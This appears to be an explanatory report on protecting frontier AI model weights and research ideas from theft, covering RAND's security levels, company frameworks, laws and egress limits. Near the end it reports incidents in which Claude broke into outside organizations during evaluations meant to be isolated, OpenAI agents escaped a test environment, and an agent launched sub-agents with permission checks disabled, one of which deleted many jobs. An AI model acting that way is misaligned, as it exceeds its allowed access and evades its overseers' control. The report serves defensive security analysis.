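An attacker who has only the researcher's password can't log in, because SL1 requires a second proof of identity, usually a text message or an authentication app. But an attacker who also tricks the researcher into revealing a code from the app can get in. If the researcher's account can copy the weights, so can the attacker, and the log will help investigators only after the theft.

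### SL2: closing the common gaps

An opportunistic professional looks for whichever company has left something unprotected, so SL2 consists mostly of applying basic protections everywhere. The security team sends employees fake phishing messages to find out who needs more training. Outside testers try to break in, and qualified staff are on call day and night.

The weights have to stay on servers, where the developer can control and monitor access to them. RAND considers it critical at this level to bring all copies together on a limited number of monitored systems, because a developer can't protect copies it doesn't know about. The detailed benchmark is looser and lets researchers copy the weights to another internal server as long as the same protections apply there. The strict version of the requirement starts only at SL3.

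The researcher now needs a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in, to access the weights. The system asks for the key at every access, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. A stolen password and app code are therefore useless without the key. An attacker who has infected the researcher's laptop could still wait for the researcher to use the key and then act through the open session. Because SL2 lets the whole relevant development team access the weights, that session might be enough to copy them.

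The researcher could copy them too. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

### SL3: assuming that someone is already inside

At SL3, the developer must assume that an attacker may be an employee, have a zero-day, or have studied the system longer than its builders have. A hacker who takes over an employee's account looks much like a disloyal employee, so many of the same measures work against both.

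The first step is to reduce the number of people who could steal the weights. In RAND's benchmark, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of the experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

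The second step is to change what those people can do. SL3 offers three kinds of restricted interface:

- Researchers use functions that the security team has reviewed, which let them run or train the model without reading its weights. The functions have to be narrow, because a researcher could copy the whole model with one that returned a single weight at a time.
- Researchers run any code they like in a secure environment that limits how much data can come out.
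- Researchers work with the weights freely in a room with no outside connections, and can't take electronic storage in or out.

Much existing software for debugging models and studying how they work gives its users full access to the weights, so it fits none of these.

RAND suggests an output limit of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. It also advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its file size, or 200 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model, because a thief may need only a rough version of each weight, or only some of the weights.

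| Accounts the thief controls | Time to copy 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 17 years |
| 10 | 20 months |
| 50 | 4 months |

The quota protects very well against one disloyal researcher but much less well against a hacker who controls many accounts. Fifty full quotas would also add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 percent of the model. The same benchmark suggests a total limit of less than 1 percent a year, so a developer would have to choose between generous quotas and a strict total.

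SL3 also requires a program against insider threats. The developer checks every employee's background, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and trains staff to report worrying behavior. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed something concerning before the arrest.

Finally, the developer needs two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. A single zero-day should then never be enough to get through both. An elite outside team tests each layer separately, with access to the system's design, its code and an employee's login. If either layer fails, the developer has to treat the whole system as having failed.

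This is the first level that should stop the attacker on the researcher's laptop from getting the weights. The researcher's account can't read them directly, and monitoring software looks for unusual traffic. Copying the full model would require approval from several people, including a senior executive. The attacker's best remaining option is to find a flaw in the interface, but that should not defeat the second layer.

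### SL4: defenses built into hardware

A state agency may have enough zero-days to compromise any program, so at SL4 the developer stops relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

The weights sit in protected setups ranging in size from one machine to a data center. Requests and answers pass through special hardware too simple to run an attacker's program. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements, though a more customized service might.

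Hardware, such as cables that can't carry much data, also limits the total output. The benchmark suggests a limit of about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, but notes that the right figure needs more research. This limit covers every continuous connection, while the 1 percent limit at SL3 covers only one kind of interface, so the higher figure is not necessarily looser. For a two-terabyte model it allows 100 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need two years to copy the useful 200 gigabytes even if nothing else used the connection. By then, a model whose value halves every six to 12 months would be worth between a sixteenth and a quarter of what it was at the start.

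The experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they would severely hamper legitimate work without stopping thieves.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated even while it is processed. The chip would create its own key, keep it on the chip, and run only approved code that can output the model's answers but not its weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. But in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against physical attacks.

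The measures for staff become stricter because a state can plant an agent. People with direct access to the weights go through a program like the one the US military uses for those who handle nuclear weapons. The security team has about 100 members, at least ten of whom have dealt with state hackers, and it can veto product decisions. The number of independent layers of security rises to four.

A state trying to get past SL3's approval rules might take over several researchers' laptops in one night, propose a malicious change to the interface from one account, and approve it from another. SL4 makes every change to the interface wait at least 24 hours, which gives the real employees a chance to notice. If nobody does, the hardware still limits how much data can leave, so the attacker would have to stay hidden for a long time, tamper with the hardware, or get help from an insider.

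### SL5: near-complete isolation

SL5 is meant to defend against the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Training and much of the research would take place on a completely isolated network. Taking information out would require approval from several people, and no more than 50 gigabytes could leave in a month. For a two-terabyte model, this limit is higher than SL4's, but SL4's limit applies to automatic traffic, whereas people have to review each transfer at SL5.

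A model that serves customers can't be completely isolated. RAND proposes keeping it in devices modeled on hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant machines that use secret keys without revealing them. The new devices would answer requests and allow limited further training but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and many design questions remained open, including how the devices could share a model among many chips.

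Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. Staff inspect the equipment about once a week for hidden devices or swapped cables. Software and hardware must come from the developer or extremely reliable suppliers. Executives and others who handle sensitive material get personal protection, because a state might threaten them. If the system fails, it stays down until staff can repair it without breaking any security rule.

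In this setting the stolen login is almost useless. The researcher can't reach the isolated network from a laptop, so the attacker can't either. Someone using the login would have to get past the guards and work alongside an authorized colleague. A login to the service that customers use would give the attacker the model's answers but not its weights. To steal the weights, the attacker would have to recruit several employees, corrupt a supplier or find a route that the defenders don't know about.

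RAND said in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5 yet, because ready-made products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. Some of the necessary work might take years, and developers would probably need help from the national security community. RAND left out measures that required new scientific research or might prove impossible, so it saw reaching SL5 as a matter of development and construction. It generally advises developers to master one level before investing in the next, but says those that need several levels within a few years should start the slowest work early.

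The first revision of an SL5 standard followed in May 2026. Thiergart and colleagues argue that AI data centers need their own security standards, which should be easy to update and designed to preserve productivity.

### Levels for research ideas

A developer at SL5 could still lose research ideas through a conversation. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, with five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) matched to the same five grades of attacker. They based the levels on their list of 44 routes and the judgment of 20 experts.

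Between 2012 and 2023, better training methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, almost a threefold gain each year. A rival a year behind that stole all of a leader's methods could therefore get the same results with about a third of the computing it would otherwise need. Unlike stolen weights, though, stolen methods are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model.

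An idea is harder to guard than weights because it may exist in code, slides, messages and several people's heads. Participants in the study's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Limits on data output don't stop the theft of research documents. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's example limits for SL3, a thief would need 57 years to copy 200 gigabytes of weights but only 15 minutes to copy a 100-kilobyte document. A researcher's stolen login also puts documents at greater risk than weights, because researchers have to open documents to do their jobs.

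Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme centers on compartmentalization, which limits each person to seeing only part of the developer's knowledge. The ISL1 measures are mostly the same as those for model weights. ISL2 adds exit procedures and an informal practice of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it.

ISL3 turns these practices into formal compartments with access lists and labeled documents, and bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption, and the developer may plant false information to trace leaks. The developer also reviews employees' publications, restricts international travel, and allows remote work only from approved places. ISL5 ends remote work on protected ideas, bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and includes on-site living quarters.

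If a developer divided a training method evenly among five compartments, a thief with one researcher's login would get a fifth of it. The researcher would also see only a fifth, and might miss an improvement that depends on how two parts work together. According to the study, compartmentalization is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

The experts agreed that compartments were needed but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof or shielded rooms. Several with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states.

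A developer can protect different assets at different levels. It might choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. The study leaves each developer to decide which ideas to protect and which to publish.

### Weaknesses of the scale

The scale depends on expert judgment, and the experts agreed least about the levels that matter most against states. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money if the first group is right, and a developer that reaches SL5 may wrongly feel safe if the second group is right.

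The definitions also don't include a probability for "likely" or a time period. Suppose an SL4 system stops 95 percent of OC4 operations. If states made 20 independent attempts, there would be about a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

A developer that has 90 percent of the SL3 measures can't assume that it has 90 percent of the protection, because attackers need only one open route. A forgotten copy of the weights, for example, can make the other defenses useless. If a developer blocked each of the 38 routes with 98 percent reliability, and the routes were independent, it would block all of them only about 46 percent of the time. The experts also agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which ones contribute most to security.

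The number of independent layers can mislead in the same way. RAND explains that stronger attackers have more zero-days, but doesn't show why two, four and eight are the right numbers of layers. The table gives the chance that an attacker gets through every layer.

| Chance of breaking each layer | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 0.8% | 0.007% |
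| 60% | 36% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |

Two good layers protect the weights better than eight weak ones. The figures also hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker only has to recruit that person.

The lists of measures go out of date as well. Each level is defined by a type of attacker, so when AI makes a criminal gang more capable, a developer needs stronger defenses to stay at the same level. A company that followed the 2024 list for SL3 might no longer meet the definition of SL3. RAND expected that the benchmarks would need correcting over time.

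For a large company, the SL3 staffing figure can also exceed the SL4 figure. At SL3, the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger. A company the size of Anthropic would need about 265 people, well above the benchmark of roughly 100 for SL4.

RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and accepts that a developer may reach the same goal with different measures. A company that says it is at SL3 could therefore mean either that it has the listed measures or that it believes it could stop an OC3 attacker. Unless outsiders have checked the claim, it is only the company's own assessment.

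More formal requirements may be coming. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed a talk titled "RAND SL3 Standard" by Jair Aguirre of RAND in its program for a July 2026 meeting on AI data center security. A standard could give auditors specific requirements to check, but confirming that a company has two layers of defense would still be easier than showing that one would hold if the other failed.

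## Which level is needed, promised and reached

Most frontier developers promise to tighten security when tests show that a model has gained a dangerous ability, rather than promising a fixed level. They do this because a model that can help build a weapon needs more protection than one that can only draft emails.

### From a test result to a security requirement

A developer names abilities that would make a stolen or misused model much more harmful, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, or the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer has to apply the protections its framework attaches to that threshold. These usually combine filters on what customers can ask with security for the weights, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters.

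A model's abilities also determine which thieves matter most. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds. A large state has its own weapons experts and would gain little from such a model, so the main worry is theft by a small group. Other thresholds cover weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did, and AI that could do the work of large research teams. Well-funded groups and states would want those abilities too, so Anthropic thinks models that have them need much stronger security.

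This approach needs conclusive tests, and many tests are inconclusive. Current models pass the readily available tests of biological knowledge, but that is weak evidence that they would help someone succeed in a laboratory. In May 2025 Anthropic avoided this problem by applying stronger protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them.

Timing is a harder problem, because a developer has to start work on the higher levels based on a forecast. A filter can be added in weeks, but SL4 needs special hardware and a much larger security team. Suppose SL4 takes two years to build and a developer starts only when a test shows that SL4 is needed. If it trains a new model every six months, it will have trained four more, each probably more dangerous than the last, before the work is done.

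### What five companies have promised

Anthropic published its first framework in 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. The table compares Anthropic's February 2026 version with four documents from 2025: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and the *Risk Management Framework* of xAI, now SpaceXAI. Companies revise these documents often, so some of the 2025 terms may have changed.

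| Company | What triggers stronger security | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | If security isn't ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Most criminal groups, activist hackers, corporate spies, and insiders without access to systems that process the weights | States that target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access to those systems | Anthropic discusses the risk in a public report and delays only in limited circumstances |
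| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, or AI self-improvement | No grade of attacker named | None named | At Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate controls |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Those that RAND's SL2 should stop for weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 for much faster AI research, SL4 for fully automated AI research | Anyone stronger than the recommended level is meant to stop | Deployment or development may go on hold |
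| Meta | A model that could significantly help with, or uniquely enable, a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | No grade of attacker named | None named | No release in the first case, and a halt to development in the second |
| xAI | None; one standard applies throughout | Motivated attackers who don't work for a state | States | No consequence specified |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to judge because it uses RAND's security levels. Its level for weapons and cyberattack risks is SL2, which is fairly modest: it stops only opportunistic professionals, and a criminal gang could probably get past it. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves much to its own judgment.

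Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. They differ from RAND's similarly named SL3, mostly in how they treat insiders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. It defines them as people who have continuing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Because the definition doesn't depend on skill, it includes an angry researcher with the right login, who is among the attackers RAND designed SL3 to stop.

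According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for offensive cyber ability, even though that subject influenced the company's August 2026 risk report more than any other. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from the public because of its hacking ability, but under the policy that ability doesn't by itself require stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do have cyber thresholds.

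Several of the promises also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind noted that its protections would lose much of their value to society if other developers didn't adopt them.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research center on AI governance. Versions of the RSP from before 2026 required a model that could dramatically speed up AI research to be secured against theft by states.

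Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is now one of the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep records of all critical development work, and have AI search those records for signs of theft or tampering.

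Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that stops while others continue may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic would have to match them. Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak security, which seems the most likely situation.

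Anthropic also dropped its fixed lists of controls for future levels, which it had found too rigid. It now says a developer should make a strong argument that its security is good enough against particular attackers. This is sensible because lists go out of date, as RAND's own benchmarks show. But an outsider can check whether a company has a listed control far more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment.

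In return, outsiders get more information. Anthropic now publishes goals for its security work and issues a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a lot, at least one outside reviewer has to see a fuller version and comment publicly. In April, Anthropic (2026) also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request such reviews. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

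The rewrite looks like a net loss for security, although a smaller one than the dropped pledge suggests. An unfinished security program could have stopped a new model under the old policy, whereas the new one mostly requires Anthropic to disclose it. But RAND had already concluded that no company could reach SL5 without government help, so Anthropic might well have had to choose between breaking the old promise and leaving frontier development to others.

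### The dispute over Anthropic's own standard

Critics had questioned Anthropic's commitments before the rewrite. On May 14, 2025, the company changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it announced that ASL-3 was in effect. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before declaring it met.

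Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a broader accusation in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage. But it keeps them in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff have access to the machines, and Google competes with Anthropic directly. The weights can't be more secure than the provider that holds them. Habryka argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy because it probably couldn't stop one of these companies from stealing them.

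Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, replied briefly that the May 2025 exclusion covered this concern. Habryka took him to mean that executives at a cloud company count as sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's definition, published the following February, allows that reading, since these executives can presumably arrange access to the machines.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about the wording, at least after May 2025, but Habryka's point about the actual risk still holds. A policy exclusion doesn't make anyone less able to copy a file, and Anthropic has since agreed to rent computing from SpaceXAI, another direct competitor. Nobody has produced evidence that a cloud provider has tried to take a customer's model, and a provider caught doing so would lose the trust its business depends on. Fear of that loss probably restrains large American companies more than any of Anthropic's technical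 controls do.

### Where the companies stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. Reuters' summary, carried by Daily Sabah, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to it.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both developers protect their models, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anthropic didn't dispute the rating in the reply Gupta reports. It said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments.

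Gupta takes the rating to mean that the companies can deter cybercriminals but perhaps not states. That is right for a company at SL3, but a company just below that level still has at least one weakness, which might be all that a criminal gang or a disloyal employee needs.

Anthropic's own documents are consistent with the lower rating. The February risk report lists ten notable controls, several of which resemble RAND's measures for SL3. They include limits on how fast data can leave, approval by a second employee for access to the weights, and a rule that only approved software can run on staff devices. Stolen credentials also shouldn't work from outside approved networks. But staff with privileged cloud accounts have to prove their identity only once an hour, while RAND's example for access to weights at SL2 is every 60 seconds. The longer interval would give an attacker who had taken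 over a laptop much more time to act, though the two rules may not apply to the same accounts.

The next report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods, and added that no frontier developer could yet stop them, ai.rud.is reports. It listed the same ten controls but removed its caveats on six of them from the public version, so outsiders can't tell which six have known weaknesses. Anthropic also expects defense to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

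Anthropic's claim about other developers deserves some caution, since Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems and looks better if everybody shares the problem. But RAND's view in 2024 and the Financial Times' sources are consistent with the claim, and no developer has publicly claimed to have reached SL4.

Several incidents in 2026 give more direct evidence of how well the companies' controls work. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that a mistake let Claude break into outside organizations during cybersecurity evaluations that should have run without internet access. Anthropic found the breaches, the first of which was in April, when it checked 141,006 such evaluations in July. It looked only because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment. Ciaran Martin, a former head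 of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in the field would see the failure as "sloppy".

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced the error to a wrongly configured environment at an outside evaluator. The episode shows that a developer can believe for three months that a system is isolated when it isn't, and SL4 and SL5 depend on isolation. It doesn't show that anybody could have stolen a model, because Anthropic doesn't keep its weights in these environments.

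In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, staff learned of the unmonitored agents from the missing jobs, not from any alarm. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record that would prove it. A thief who copied files and deleted nothing might have left no such clue. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all staff and all use of sensitive machines.

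Less is known about OpenAI's defenses. Babel's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times article from July 2025, describes a policy that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2024 to limit who could see new algorithms. Staff developing the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI also moved much of its technology to isolated systems, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked internet connections unless someone had specifically approved them. It appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board and hired Palantir's head of security. These are improvements, and some match measures at SL3 or above, but a list of measures from unnamed company sources isn't enough to establish which level OpenAI has reached.

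Neither summary of the Financial Times report gives a rating for Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. Google may be better placed than the others because it owns its data centers, designs many of its chips and has decades of experience as a target of state hackers.

Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, including better physical security as it builds its own data centers. It also thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. On this timeline, it may have models that need SL4 security several months before it meets this goal, and it doesn't claim that meeting the goal would bring it to SL4.

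By October 2026 the company had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and begun using some of the controls, but it hadn't added matching physical protection. In May it had said it doubted isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. It has also built a tool that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help it notice sabotage.

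### How much security is enough

One position is that SL3 is enough for now. The clearest catastrophic risk from a stolen model is that a small group uses it to make a weapon, and SL3 should stop most such groups from taking it. While ordinary security gaps remain, closing them also protects more per hour of work than starting on SL4. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed a deadline for its high-security prototype by four and a half months to concentrate on general hardening, which it thought would do more for safety.

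The argument is persuasive about the order of work, but less so about the level to aim for. States now have reasons unrelated to biological weapons to want current models, such as finding software flaws and attacking encryption. An operation of the kind RAND calls OC4 costs up to $10 million. Even if SL3 stopped nine of every ten such operations, a state that kept trying would pay an average of up to $100 million per success, not counting any punishment, which is far less than a frontier model costs to develop. SL3 may be enough to prevent a particular kind of catastrophe, but theft would still be worth the cost to a state.

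Others want SL4 or SL5 in place before AI can automate AI research. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and Google DeepMind's framework both specify SL4 for that stage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had warned the company's board about security, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that developers would need defenses against the full effort of a state and would have to start building them immediately.

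Automation makes theft more damaging, as a simplified race shows. Anthropic sets its threshold at a model that could fit two years of ordinary AI progress into one. Suppose the leader reaches it with an eight-month lead, measured in ordinary progress, and the follower has the same amount of computing power. Without theft, the follower needs eight months to reach the threshold. The leader makes 16 months of ordinary progress in that time, so its lead doubles. If the follower steals the model on the first day, the lead disappears. The leader is then deprived of the 16-month lead it would have had, compared with eight months if an earlier model had been stolen.

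SL4 may be too low for such a model. A state would surely give top priority to stealing a model that could double the speed of its research, and only SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations. Anthropic partly allows for this by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers. It also suggests that developers under a credible common safety regime wouldn't have to guard against theft by one another, which would lower the level needed. Nobody has set up such a regime, and it would have to include China to make much difference.

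A third group doubts that strong security is worth the trouble while rivals are only months behind. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official now at the Center for a New American Security, told Gallagher and colleagues in the summer of 2026 that China would have an equivalent of Mythos by the end of the year or early in 2027. Mythos Preview had been in use since at least April. If he is right, perfect security for its weights would have kept the ability from China for less than a year. Leaked ideas and distillation would shorten that further, and the developer might have moved faster with fewer restrictions.

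This objection loses force because higher levels such as SL4 take years to build. The choice a developer makes now affects its models of 2028 or 2029, and nobody knows how far apart the leaders will be then. A lead of a few months can also be valuable if defenders use it, for example to fix software flaws found with a new model. Most countries and all criminal gangs are much further behind than China's best developers, so their alternative to theft is to wait for somebody to publish comparable weights.

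The objection does show that SL4 for the weights has a limited payoff if research ideas stay at ISL1.

The case for reaching full SL3 quickly is very strong, because no one's argument requires leaving models open to gangs and disgruntled employees. The case for SL4 and SL5 depends on how soon AI will automate research and how large the lead will be, and both are uncertain. Parts of the work for SL4 and SL5 take years, so waiting until these questions are settled amounts to deciding against those levels.

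### What the law requires

According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. None of these laws requires developers to reach a particular RAND level.

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding law. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt suitable measures. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the act's requirement applies either way.

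The developer still sets the goal. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote an example framework based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, with blanks for a company to fill in. How strict the completed framework is depends on what the company writes and whether the European Commission accepts it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

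Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic describes its compliance with laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its scaling policy, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise made in that policy.

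Under SB 53, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report that a spy agency had copied a model and used it quietly. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Federal policy is mostly guidance. NIST's draft analysis of data center security, from July 2026, could become the basis for audits, but companies don't have to follow it. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord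 to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. An auditor would still be useful if it tested whether the defenses work and published the results, because so far the public has only the companies' word and anonymous sources.

In June Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger rules that would require frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, publish the results and answer to an agency with the power to act. Rules for every developer would remove the competitive problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause pledge. They might also give large developers an advantage over small ones that can't afford to comply.

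### How other dangerous industries handle it

American nuclear power plants have a security rule that resembles RAND's scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that every plant must be able to stop, including their weapons and possible help from insiders, and keeps the details secret. At least once every three years, a team of mock attackers tries to get past each plant's guards, so a plant can't pass just by having the right equipment. AI developers currently decide for themselves which attackers to defend against and how much to publish about whether they could stop them.

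The electricity grid uses a different arrangement, which might suit AI better because most of the expertise is inside the companies. An industry body writes the cybersecurity standards, and a federal regulator approves them and makes them compulsory, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The weakness is that grid standards can take years to agree on, while a list of measures for AI can go out of date within a year.

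A security program with a fragile legal basis can lapse, as one for chemical plants did. The federal program set security requirements for about 3,200 high-risk sites and checked people with access against the government's terrorist watch list. After Congress let it expire in July 2023, companies could keep their fences and cameras but could not check the watch list themselves.

These industries had an easier problem in one respect. US rules don't require nuclear plants to defend themselves against an attack by a foreign government, because that is the federal government's job. A frontier developer that aims for SL4 or SL5 is trying to provide that kind of defense itself.

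### What only governments can supply

Gupta reports that Rosen told the Financial Times developers would need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, emphasized instead that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". The two demands are compatible. Most of SL3 requires no secret knowledge, so a company that falls short of it can't blame the government, but beyond SL3 companies are partly guessing.

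When a developer decides how to spend its security budget, it has to make the same judgments about states on which RAND's experts disagreed. It might spend heavily on shielded rooms when the likely attacker prefers to corrupt a supplier, or the reverse. An intelligence agency that had watched foreign services could tell the developer which routes they use, which suppliers they have compromised, and perhaps which of the developer's employees they have approached.

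Agencies may withhold a warning because it can reveal how they learned of an attack, or because they want to keep a zero-day for their own operations. Staff generally need a security clearance to receive classified information, and the US grants clearances only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. A few cleared people on each company's security team could still receive the warnings and turn them into instructions for everyone else.

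Governments can also test defenses more realistically than hired hackers can. A team from an intelligence agency might have a stock of zero-days built up over years and the legal authority to intercept equipment shipments, and hired hackers have neither. But the developer would have to accept that a government agency was learning how to access its weights, and RAND's warning about a developer's own government applies here.

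Punishment is the other thing a company can't provide, and it works better when security is already good. If a defense stops 99 percent of $10 million operations, an attacker spends an average of $1 billion per success, which could still be worthwhile for a model worth $2 billion. If sanctions and expelled spies add an expected $20 million to the cost of each attempt, the average rises to $3 billion, because the attacker needs about a hundred attempts per success. Against a defense that stops only half of the attempts, the same penalty would add $40 million per success.

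## How a facility is built to withstand a state

SL4 and SL5 call for several independent layers of defense. The simplest is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the facility, which works even if an intruder controls every computer inside.

### Egress limits

The time a thief needs to copy the weights is

t = S ÷ (f × B)

where S is the size of the files, B is the rate at which the facility sends data out, and f is the share of that flow that the thief can use without anyone noticing.

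The size of the weights alone does little to protect them. At 10 gigabits a second, an attacker can copy out two terabytes in about 27 minutes. If the hardware limits outbound transfers to one megabyte a second, the same copy takes about 23 days, which gives staff more time to notice.

A model that serves customers has to send them its answers, so the limit can't be lower than that traffic. Suppose a model writes a million tokens a second across all its customers. At about four bytes per token, that is four megabytes of text a second. A thief who used the whole connection would have the weights in 5.8 days, but customers would stop getting answers and the developer would hear about it within minutes. A thief who had to hide in 1 percent of the traffic would need about 580 days. By then, a model that loses half its value every six to 12 months would be worth between 11 and 33 percent of its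 original value.

| Change from this example | Data the thief needs | Outgoing text per second | Time if the thief hides in 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | 4 megabytes | 580 days |
| The model is five times larger | 10 terabytes | 4 megabytes | 7.9 years |
| The service has ten times the traffic | 2 terabytes | 40 megabytes | 58 days |
| The thief accepts a compressed copy, a tenth of the size | 200 gigabytes | 4 megabytes | 58 days |
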